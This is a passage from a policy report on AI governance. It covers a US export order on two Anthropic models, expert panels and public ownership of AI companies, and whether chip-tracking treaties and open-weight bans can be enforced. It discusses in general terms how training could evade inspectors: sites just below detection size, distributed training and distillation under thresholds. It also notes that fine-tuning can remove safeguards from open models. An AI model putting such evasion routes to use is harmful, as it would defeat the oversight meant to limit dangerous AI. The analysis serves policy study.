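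None of this stopped anybody from training a model. The licence requirement applied to exporting or transferring two finished models, and Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. In the table of permission to train and permission to use at the start of this report, the two models subject to the requirement stayed in the top row throughout and changed only columns.

The order could still have affected development through Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. He also predicted that a lasting control would make it much harder for American developers to hire people from abroad. Eighteen days was too short to test the prediction about hiring.

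### A head start for defenders

The main argument for choosing who gets a model first is that cyberattacks and the work of preventing them often begin with the discovery of the same software flaw. If a bank's engineers find a flaw before criminals do, they can repair it. If everybody gets the model on the same day, criminals can start looking at once, while the bank still has to write the repair, test it and install it on thousands of computers. A few weeks of restricted access could let the bank do much of this work before criminals get the model.

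The executive order contains much of what such a plan would need. It provides for a clearing house to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and distribute fixes, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the new models where appropriate. Even De Mooy, a critic of the administration's process, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle.

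The case for restricting access is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and nobody in the dispute proposed giving it to everyone. The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its safeguards worked. If the bypass exposed only what people could already get from Kimi K2.7, keeping Fable 5 from the public gave defenders no advantage over attackers. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a serious bypass eventually, but that is true of every hosted model. So if the government replied that a first bypass suggests there will be others, that wouldn't explain why officials should withdraw Fable 5 in particular.

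The way officials intervened also worked against their aim. The order cut defenders off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objected that it did so with no warning or transition period. OpenAI similarly complained that its own restricted release kept its best tools from cyber defenders and international partners. It agreed to the limits as a short-term step but did not want them to become the norm. A head start helps only the organisations that get it, and a small hospital is less likely than a Fortune 500 company to be among the first hundred.

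### Who gets on the list

The government has not published how it chose those organisations. De Mooy says the choice may be the most consequential part of the process, because an organisation with early access to the best model gains a commercial advantage as well as better security. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups may never get a chance to argue for a place. In August the White House said it would not publish the framework it had developed under the executive order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would know the details.

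Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could show an attacker what officials can and can't detect. De Mooy argues that governments have long dealt with this problem by publishing the rule and keeping the test secret. American export regulations, for example, stated the encryption key length above which a product needed a licence, while the assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and the criteria for early access. She also proposes that a model go on general release automatically when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons in writing. Developers could appeal.

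Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable abilities. But officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later, which suggests that they were worried about the technology and not only about one company. They also said they had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before issuing the order. This evidence isn't enough to determine their motives. A published threshold would make those motives matter less, because anyone could see whether officials had applied it equally.

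Foreign users have the clearest grievance. Officials were worried about military and intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada. It made no exception for staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The order also took effect immediately. A narrower order, with some notice, might have let Anthropic block particular countries or require identity checks instead. Such checks have limits. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that an American business may have built the model into its own software, where foreign employees could use it without logging in to Anthropic's service. The business would then need to check them as well.

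Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts. Anthropic would be subject to that procedure itself, although a large company can more easily afford to comply than a small competitor can. In May, before any of this happened, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that a review run by intelligence agencies and shaped by AI companies would be no better than leaving the decision to a few chief executives. Hatheway wanted universities and nonprofits to have enough money, computing power and access to test the models themselves and publish what they found.

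## What expert panels are asked to decide, and who decides about ownership

Hatheway's universities and nonprofits would join a growing number of bodies, some existing and some only proposed, that bring outside expertise to decisions about AI. Most examine finished models or help write rules, though people often describe them as overseeing the development of AI. Hardly any have a say in who owns the models or the companies.

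### Four bodies and their powers

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest subject and the least power. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their main job is to write an annual report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments how serious a danger looks but not what to do about it. The panel does not cover military AI. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as their first co-chairs.

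The EU's scientific panel is closer to enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 experts on 1 June. They advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, on how to test and classify those models. Their strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is capable enough to fall under the strictest rules. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes.

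*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes on a full panel. A member working on a task can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office can refuse the request, for instance if it doubts that the information would be kept secure.

California's SB 1047 would have created a board with more authority over rules. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that this Board of Frontier Models would "oversee the development of these models", but the California Legislature's *SB 1047* gave it a narrower job. A state agency would have needed the board's approval for its annual updates to the amounts of training and fine-tuning computation that brought a model under the law, its binding rules for audits, and its guidance on preventing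 catastrophic harm. The board's nine members could therefore have settled which training runs the law covered, but they would not have approved or rejected individual models or training runs.

The newest of the four proposals is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. It proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises stockbrokers under a federal agency. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic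 also want outside testing before public release.

### Finished models more often than training runs

The table adds three other bodies, which the following pages describe.

| Body | Status | Question it answers | What the question concerns | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | At work since March 2026 | What does research show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | All stages, in general terms | No |
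| EU scientific panel | At work since June 2026 | Which general-purpose models pose serious risks? | Mainly release | No, but its alert lets the Commission act |
| SB 1047's board | Governor vetoed the bill in 2024 | Which models should the law cover, and how should audits work? | Mainly training | Yes, through the rules it approves |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal from July 2026 | Is this frontier model safe enough to deploy? | Release | Not at first, but later yes |
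| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel | In a 2025 contract, since dropped | Has OpenAI built AGI? | Commercial rights | Yes, the two companies |
| SB 1047's computing consortium | Governor vetoed the bill in 2024 | How should a public computing cluster work? | Ownership of computers | No, it reports to the legislature |
| Sanders's commission | In a bill from June 2026 | How should the public use its half of the shares? | Ownership of companies | Yes, through its votes |

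Three of the seven bodies (the EU panel, Hassabis's standards body and the AGI panel) judge particular models, which in practice are finished or nearly finished. None of the seven approves individual training runs. The usual claim about expert panels is therefore right about ownership but slightly imprecise about development, because the experts mostly get involved at release or later. Seven bodies are too few for a survey, and a list of licensing schemes would look different, since the regulator in ControlAI's plan and the inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty would both rule on individual training runs.

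Experts tend to focus on finished models because they can test them. Under Hassabis's definition, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, and nobody can run those benchmarks on a model until it exists.

A body like the one Hassabis describes might never see a model that its developer doesn't intend to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. To remedy this, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies commit money and access, including access to internal systems, for several years at a time. Hassabis's one idea that applies to training itself is that the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He leaves open who would make that decision and what would happen to a company that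 refused.

### Why ownership goes to other people

Whether a model is dangerous is partly a question of fact. To test whether a model can break into a hospital's network, for example, testers can build a copy of the network, let the model attack it a hundred times and count the successes. The testers' politics should not affect the count. If any attacks succeed, they can also estimate how much a new safeguard would reduce that number.

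Whether three successes in a hundred are too many depends on how much risk people will accept in return for what the model can do for them, and an engineer's opinion on that has no special weight. Expert panels make such judgements all the time, usually by setting a threshold, and they have a measurement to start from. But no test can show whether the next dollar of an AI company's profit should go to its shareholders, its employees or a schoolteacher in Ohio. An economist can predict the effects of each choice, but legislatures, courts and voters have to choose. Hassabis wants technical experts to assess models, but writes that questions about a new economic model "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone".

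Regulators rarely need ownership to prevent harm. In the United States, taking a company's shares would be much harder than restricting what it does, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

SB 1047 divided the work in this way within a single bill. For the safety rules, it reserved board seats for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, alongside academics and others. It gave the planning of CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster, to a separate consortium of 14 people, which would have included representatives of labour organisations and consumer advocates as well as universities and technical experts. The consortium would have reported to the legislature on costs, funding and who should get to use the machines. The parallel is only partial, because the public would have owned computers, not models or companies.

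Another, less flattering explanation is that AI executives have helped shape the debate about expert panels and have little reason to invite a panel to reconsider who owns their companies. This can't be the full explanation, because some of the companies have raised the subject themselves. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Sanders bill in the table, quotes OpenAI as proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic as proposing national funds "with stakes in AI". Both quotations are about sharing the gains and don't mention giving the public a vote.

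Experts sometimes comment on how AI's power and benefits are distributed. The UN panel's first report warned that countries relying on foreign models may lose "practical control" over "standards, safeguards and local fit", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. In response, the panel, with the UN's help, proposed a Global AI Fund. The panel can describe the problem and suggest funding, but governments would have to pay.

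### When experts did recommend ownership

The clearest exception dates from early 1946, when the US government asked a small group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. They worked for a committee led by Dean Acheson, then the under secretary of state, and produced what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

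The consultants first considered leaving nuclear plants in national hands and sending inspectors. They decided this would fail because making fuel for a power station involves much of the same work as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge the intentions of the people running the plant. The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium supplies and own and run the plants that could produce bomb material. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes, under lighter supervision. This would make inspection much easier, since any dangerous plant outside the authority would be illegal whatever its owners said it was for.

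So a group with technical expertise did recommend a change of ownership, but its reason was control much more than the distribution of profits. The consultants had no power to carry out their plan. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the authority was never created. That year Congress adopted a similar arrangement within the United States, making the government the owner of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that produced it.

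The same reasoning could apply to AI if inspectors couldn't tell safe training from dangerous training in a private data centre. MIRI's draft treaty doesn't go that far, since it lets companies keep their chips, subject to inspection. Forethought's Intelsat plan comes closer, because the international project would own its models.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft provides a different kind of exception. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that if it declared it had built AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Verification would have ended the large share of revenue that OpenAI was paying Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if those rights hadn't already expired in 2030.

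Even here, the companies decided between themselves who deserved the money and left the panel one factual question on which the terms depended. The panel's answer would not have changed who owned OpenAI's shares, so Microsoft would have kept its stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion.

The factual question was awkward because people disagree about what AGI means. A panel choosing between two reasonable definitions would in effect have been choosing which of two companies would benefit financially. The contract had its own definition, which the companies said in February 2026 was unchanged, according to Willison (2026).

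In April the companies amended the agreement, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the expert panel, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. The companies replaced an expert judgement with fixed dates and a cap, which are much harder to dispute.

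### Half the shares for the public

Most proposals about ownership come from politicians and political thinkers. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock instead of cash. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Companies with other kinds of business would have to split those off.

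The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, writes in *An End to AI Competition?* that companies would have to issue new shares to the government. A company with 100 shares would create 100 more and hand them over. Existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company, so an investor with 27% would end up with 13.5%. The rule would apply to every class of stock, including the special shares with extra votes that founders often hold.

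The shares would go into a national fund. By Sanders's estimate it would be worth $7 trillion, and it would pay out 5% of its value each year:

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

That is about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the companies paid too little in dividends to cover these payments, the fund might have to sell shares, and the public would lose the votes attached to those shares.

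A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, another to an expert in managing large funds, and others to representatives of labour, privacy and public safety. The bill gives most of the seats to political appointees and representatives of particular interests rather than to experts, as one would expect for decisions about who gains and who loses.

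Sanders wants the commission to influence company decisions as well as collect dividends. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," he said in a statement from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The commission would cast all the votes attached to the public's shares and choose the fund's representatives on each company's board. These directors would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when doing so reduced profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an earlier newspaper article by Sanders, described "equal representation" on each board and a power to block harmful decisions.

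With half the votes, the public directors could block new proposals but could not reverse earlier decisions on their own. Suppose a company's board has ten members, including five public directors from the commission, and the managers ask for $10 billion to train a new model. If all five public directors vote no, the proposal fails. But if the board had already approved the money and the public directors wanted to stop the run, they would need a sixth vote, because a tied motion fails. The bill makes that vote somewhat easier to get by extending protection from lawsuits to other directors who side with the commission.

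Slowing down the whole industry would be harder. The commission would have no votes in foreign companies or in a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to "coordinate" how the companies compete. A decision to slow every company's training at once might well break that rule, although American Action Forum worries that directors with identical instructions would coordinate anyway. The commission would also have a financial reason to hesitate, because everyone's yearly payment would shrink if slower development lowered the value of the fund.

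The bill combines two things that a government could do separately. A licensing law could slow training, and a fund without voting rights could pay dividends. Alaska's fund, which began with oil money, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 without the state running the oil companies. Sanders can fairly reply that companies can lobby against a law or look for ways around it, whereas a director sees the plans before anyone carries them out. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but noted support across parties for sharing AI profits with the public.

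### A public option, or shares for anyone who can pay

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has long argued for another kind of public ownership, in which governments fund and build their own AI models that compete with the companies' models and answer to the public. Switzerland has done this on a modest scale with Apertus, an open model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025. This approach leaves existing shareholders alone, so it avoids the fight that the Sanders bill would start. It would also give people who distrust the companies an alternative. But it adds a developer without restraining the others, and it would not help people who mainly want to slow AI down.

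The open global investment model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2025, would leave AGI development to one or more corporations and let people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. Governments would promise not to seize the companies, and the companies' managers would face stronger internal checks than usual. The country where a company is based would still regulate it. Bostrom thinks this would be easier to arrange quickly than an international project, because stock markets and company law already exist.

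Under Bostrom's model, a foreign government with a large holding in an American AI company would gain from its success and have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. But shares go to those who can afford them. A Norwegian pensioner would probably do well through Norway's huge state fund, while a farmer in Malawi would probably own nothing unless somebody bought shares for them. Foreign shareholders also could not overrule the home government if it restricted the company's models to its own citizens. The model spreads profits and some votes but leaves power over training and use largely with the companies and the state that regulates them.

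### Experts with interests of their own

All of these expert bodies face the complaint that the people who know most about AI often work for the companies that build it, or depend on them for money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that four members of the UN panel, a tenth of the total, have their main jobs at big American technology firms. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a September investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

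Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, had already objected in July that the panel asked the public to take its independence on trust. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each had given or on what conditions, and its report did not include the members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anybody has captured the panel. They also note that the report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relies on those developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do. Removing every industry employee from the panel would not end that reliance.

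One argument for allowing people from industry on a panel is that they have much of the expertise, so a panel without them would know less. Another is that the UN panel can't issue orders, so a biased member could slant a report but couldn't block a competitor's model. Conflicts of interest matter more when a body has more power, and the rules on them should be stricter for more powerful bodies.

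The rules for these panels limit conflicts of interest to some extent. The UN requires candidates to disclose their conflicts. The EU panel, whose alerts can set off an investigation, requires this too, publishes the declarations, and bars anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. That bar applies only during the two-year term, so an engineer could leave a developer one month and join the panel the next. SB 1047 would have reserved a board seat for the AI industry but barred members from having any financial interest in a company under the board's authority. Someone from a smaller firm outside that authority could presumably have filled the seat.

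Hassabis's standards body is an exception to the pattern. It could eventually keep a model off the American market, a stronger power over individual products than any of the others would have, but most of its money would probably come from the industry. He has a practical reason for this, since testing frontier models takes expensive computers and highly paid staff. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. Under their proposal, industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral sources would fund the people who define what "safe" means, and public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. In July the White House was reviewing a plan similar to Hassabis's. The accord it signed with six companies in September has each company hire its own auditor,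 which leaves the same conflict of interest.

Governments, like companies, can put pressure on experts. When countries negotiated the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to help guide it, and richer countries strongly opposed this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report. Closer government involvement can slow a panel's work. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the UN, line by line, and its reports take six or seven years. An AI report that took that long would describe models that were no longer in use.

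### Experts without a mandate

Even an honest expert has no mandate from the public. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines jobs, privacy or inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and allied governments. This would widen the range of views, but the organisations are not elected either.

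Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for years that ordinary citizens chosen by lot should have much more power over public decisions. The usual form is a citizens' assembly, and Ireland's is the best-known example. From 2016, 99 citizens selected to resemble the population met over several weekends, with a judge as chair, to consider the country's ban on abortion. They heard from campaigners, and from doctors and lawyers who explained the medicine and the law. The citizens, who had no professional stake in the issue, discussed the evidence, weighed the values involved and voted to recommend change. Parliament then put the matter to a referendum, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed.

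An assembly would be poorly suited to reviewing individual models. The Irish citizens spent about five months on abortion, while Hassabis's reviewers would have 30 days for each model. A hundred people picked by lot also couldn't tell whether a cyberattack test was any good. They could sensibly decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for better medicine, and leave specialists to test models against that standard. They could also decide whether the public should own part of the companies. Assemblies still have weaknesses, because somebody chooses which experts the citizens hear, and a government can ignore advice it dislikes.

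Defenders of expert panels can point out that most of them were never meant to make the final decision. The EU panel sends its alert to the Commission, which decides what to do and can be challenged in court. This defence is weaker for a body whose test results alone determine whether a company may sell its product. If Congress created such a body, the law could set the acceptable level of risk, or at least require the body to publish its thresholds and let elected officials overturn them. Otherwise the experts would make a political decision each time they chose a passing score.

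## Which kind of control can be enforced

A safety test, a ceiling on training or a list of approved customers achieves nothing if a developer can ignore it without anybody noticing. Every proposal therefore depends on what officials can detect and whom they can stop. Koonin thinks governments can enforce rules on use within their own borders but not limits on training. Scher and colleagues instead propose inspectors who would look for people training new models and mostly leave the users of existing ones alone.

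### Koonin's argument that inspectors would find nothing

Koonin compares AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have partly managed to contain. A country that wants a bomb needs large plants and rare materials. Satellites can photograph the plants, and instruments can detect the tremors and airborne traces of a test. The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore send inspectors to a particular building to measure a particular material. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded the agency for a while, but its inspectors knew what to look for.

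Biological weapons are harder to detect because a good laboratory may be enough to make them, but screening DNA orders can catch dangerous ones, and a country that vaccinated its own people before an attack might reveal its plans. Koonin finds no equivalent clues in AI. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers is "indistinguishable from a weather-forecasting workload". The methods are also public, so he thinks a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account.

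Renting 2,048 H100 chips for three months to train the model in Koonin's example costs almost $9 million. The cloud provider would know who was paying, how many chips they had rented and for how long. The example shows that a training run is hard to recognise from outside the building, but it is much less convincing as evidence that the run could be hidden from the company that owns the building, or from an inspector whom that company has to let in.

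His argument is stronger when a government trains models in its own data centres and refuses to admit inspectors. Other countries then have to find the site from a distance, and their chances of finding it depend on how big the site has to be.

### Sixteen chips

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would have 120 days to locate every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

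Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the time needed to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The imagined model would take 31 years on the same chips, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 2,500.

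Using a model is far less demanding. The imagined model needs only about 1.4 × 10^11 operations for each token. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their top speed at this work, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. At 10%, the sixteen chips would produce:

16 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (1.4 × 10^11) ≈ 11,400 tokens a second

That is nearly a billion tokens a day, enough for about two million answers of 500 tokens each. Large-scale training therefore needs far more hardware than use does, so officials who track chips are much more likely to detect training than use.

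The table shows what larger groups of chips could do. It assumes 40% of top speed and 700 watts per chip.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Training in three months | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | The draft leaves them unmonitored |
| 320 | 224 kilowatts | 10^24 FLOP | Poor without help from local officials |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Intelligence services could probably locate them |
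| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Good, because such a site is hard to hide |

The second row is a problem for the treaty. About 320 chips, worth around $10 million, could reach the ceiling in three months, but Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find only data centres with around 10,000 chips or more. A secret site just below that size could reach thirty times the ceiling in the same period.

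To find smaller sites, the plan relies on sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and whistleblowers. These methods should work well in a country that wants to comply, but they are less reliable in one that wants to cheat, because the officials who hold the records work for its government. Foreign inspectors could demand to visit a building, but they would need some reason to suspect it. They could also compare declared chips with factory output, since most AI chips come from Taiwan, though that would help more with new chips than with those buyers already have.

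### Telling training from use

Inspectors inside a declared data centre would still have to work out what the chips were doing. In ordinary training, all the chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their corrections to its weights, so a lot of data flows between them. Chips running a model for customers can work in small groups, with little data passing between groups. The pattern of traffic is therefore a clue to what the chips are doing, and the code is a better one if inspectors can read it.

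Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would at first depend on inspectors being on site, because current chips have no secure way to report what they are running. They think it would take another two to five years to develop a method that could withstand tampering by a capable government.

Newer training methods make the inspectors' work harder. Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference, because the model spends much of the run producing attempts at a task. Other methods let distant sites train one model while exchanging little data. Ansari (2026) warns in *Beyond Training* that each site can then look like an ordinary computing centre. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single group wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips are connected.

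### What could make sixteen chips enough

The gap between training and use is large today, but three developments could narrow it. One is better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the five-year run takes 20 months after one year of progress, under seven months after two years and about ten weeks after three. To keep the same margin of safety, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to five, then two, then less than one. Scher and colleagues accept that, if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that governments could not decently monitor them. MIRI's own study of recent models suggested that the computation needed falls by a factor of at least 16 each year, which would cut the five-year run to under four months after one year.

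The chip limit therefore depends on the draft's restrictions on research, which are harder to enforce because a researcher can have a useful idea without buying chips.

Another threat is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Someone with sixteen H100s could run an open 70-billion-parameter model at 11,400 tokens a second and produce 100 billion tokens of worked answers in about 100 days. Training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on those answers would then take 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 7 billion × 100 billion), or about eight days. The whole project would take less than four months, and the training would use less than half the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

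The smaller model would usually remain weaker than its teacher, so a ceiling on large models would also limit what people could copy from them. But it would not affect the strong models that already exist. As Harvard Law Review notes, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract abilities from its models by questioning them systematically. Tech Policy Press reports that some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in response to alleged distillation. These accusations show that American developers and officials take the method seriously, but they don't establish how much of any Chinese model's ability came from American ones.

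Finally, a developer can spend more computation when the model is in use. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, twenty independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). This works best where a computer can check the answers, as with a program that has to pass a test. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. The hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, but the lower figure is the same as MIRI's ceiling.

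However, twenty attempts at a problem take about twenty times as much computation as one, so anyone who wanted to do this for millions of problems would need a large data centre, which chip tracking would still detect. It would be harder to detect a small group that wants to solve one dangerous problem and can leave sixteen chips running for a month.

On these figures, Koonin is wrong that large training runs leave nothing to find, at least while they need thousands of chips. His case is stronger for the later period, because a treaty would work best soon after it began and would need steadily tighter limits or an effective way to slow research to keep working.

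### After somebody publishes the weights

Control of use fails at a different point, when a developer publishes a model's weights. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download them in about 19 minutes and then disconnect the computer from the internet, putting the model beyond the developer's reach.

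*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the user can also fine-tune away the safeguards built into the model. Fine-tuning doesn't remove safeguards outside the weights, such as a separate filter or a limit on the number of requests, but a person who runs a private copy can leave them out.

Export controls can restrict some transfers of a model's weights before they are published. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie explained that developers would need a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world, but that the rule did not control open-weight models. So a developer might have needed permission to send the weights to one company abroad, but not to publish them for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

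American export regulations also contain a general exception for software already in wide circulation. This makes some sense, since a licence requirement cannot stop foreigners from getting software they can already download. It also means that the controls are weakest for widely circulated models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. The most obvious point is hardware. A foreign laboratory that has downloaded every American open model still needs chips to train a better one, and a company that wants to serve millions of people needs chips to run one. But chip controls do little to stop someone who needs only two H100s, which together have enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter model.

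A government can also stop its own developers from publishing their next model. China proposed new AI export controls in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted them as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, although it wasn't doing so yet. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had already cautioned against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's praise for open source in a July speech. Xi also called in that speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two aims.

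In June, the US restricted the hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied at once, but the government had no such power over a copy of a Chinese model in Lagos or Berlin. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. An order that is easy to enforce against a company can still fail to keep the ability from the people it targets.

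### What a ban on open weights would involve

*Where the Weight Lies*, a November 2026 article on the legal website Lawfare, examined what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether the ban covers publishing, hosting or running a model.

A ban on publishing model weights would be the easiest to enforce at home, because few companies can train a leading model and a government knows where to find them. Legislators would still have to choose which models to include. A ban on publishing any weights would include a student's program for recognising birdsong. A compute threshold would exempt that program but could fail to cover a small model distilled from a large one.

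A ban on hosting would require websites to take down the files and perhaps internet providers to block foreign copies. Determined users could still get them from a friend on a pocket-sized drive.

A ban on running the models would be far more intrusive. Officials would need to know what people were doing with as few as two chips, whereas MIRI's draft exempts groups of up to sixteen. They would have to search private computers or require every chip to transmit data on how its owner uses it.

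Governments could instead allow open models but require developers to verify the identity of anyone who downloads them. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that such export controls would destroy the openness that makes the models useful and do little about misuse by Americans. Another Just Security article warns that if the United States ended its own open-weight development, governments, universities and startups would build on Chinese models, because they often can't afford to train their own or rely entirely on an expensive hosted one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's release of free model weights as a deliberate strategy to sell the products around them and profit from the dependence that follows.

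These objections are persuasive against a ban by one country. They are weaker against an agreement that included China, although that would bring back the problem of making countries comply. They also don't show that open models should be exempt from every rule. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks before release. A government can check compliance with that duty, because it falls on a known company that still has the only copy of the model.

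### Watching models in use

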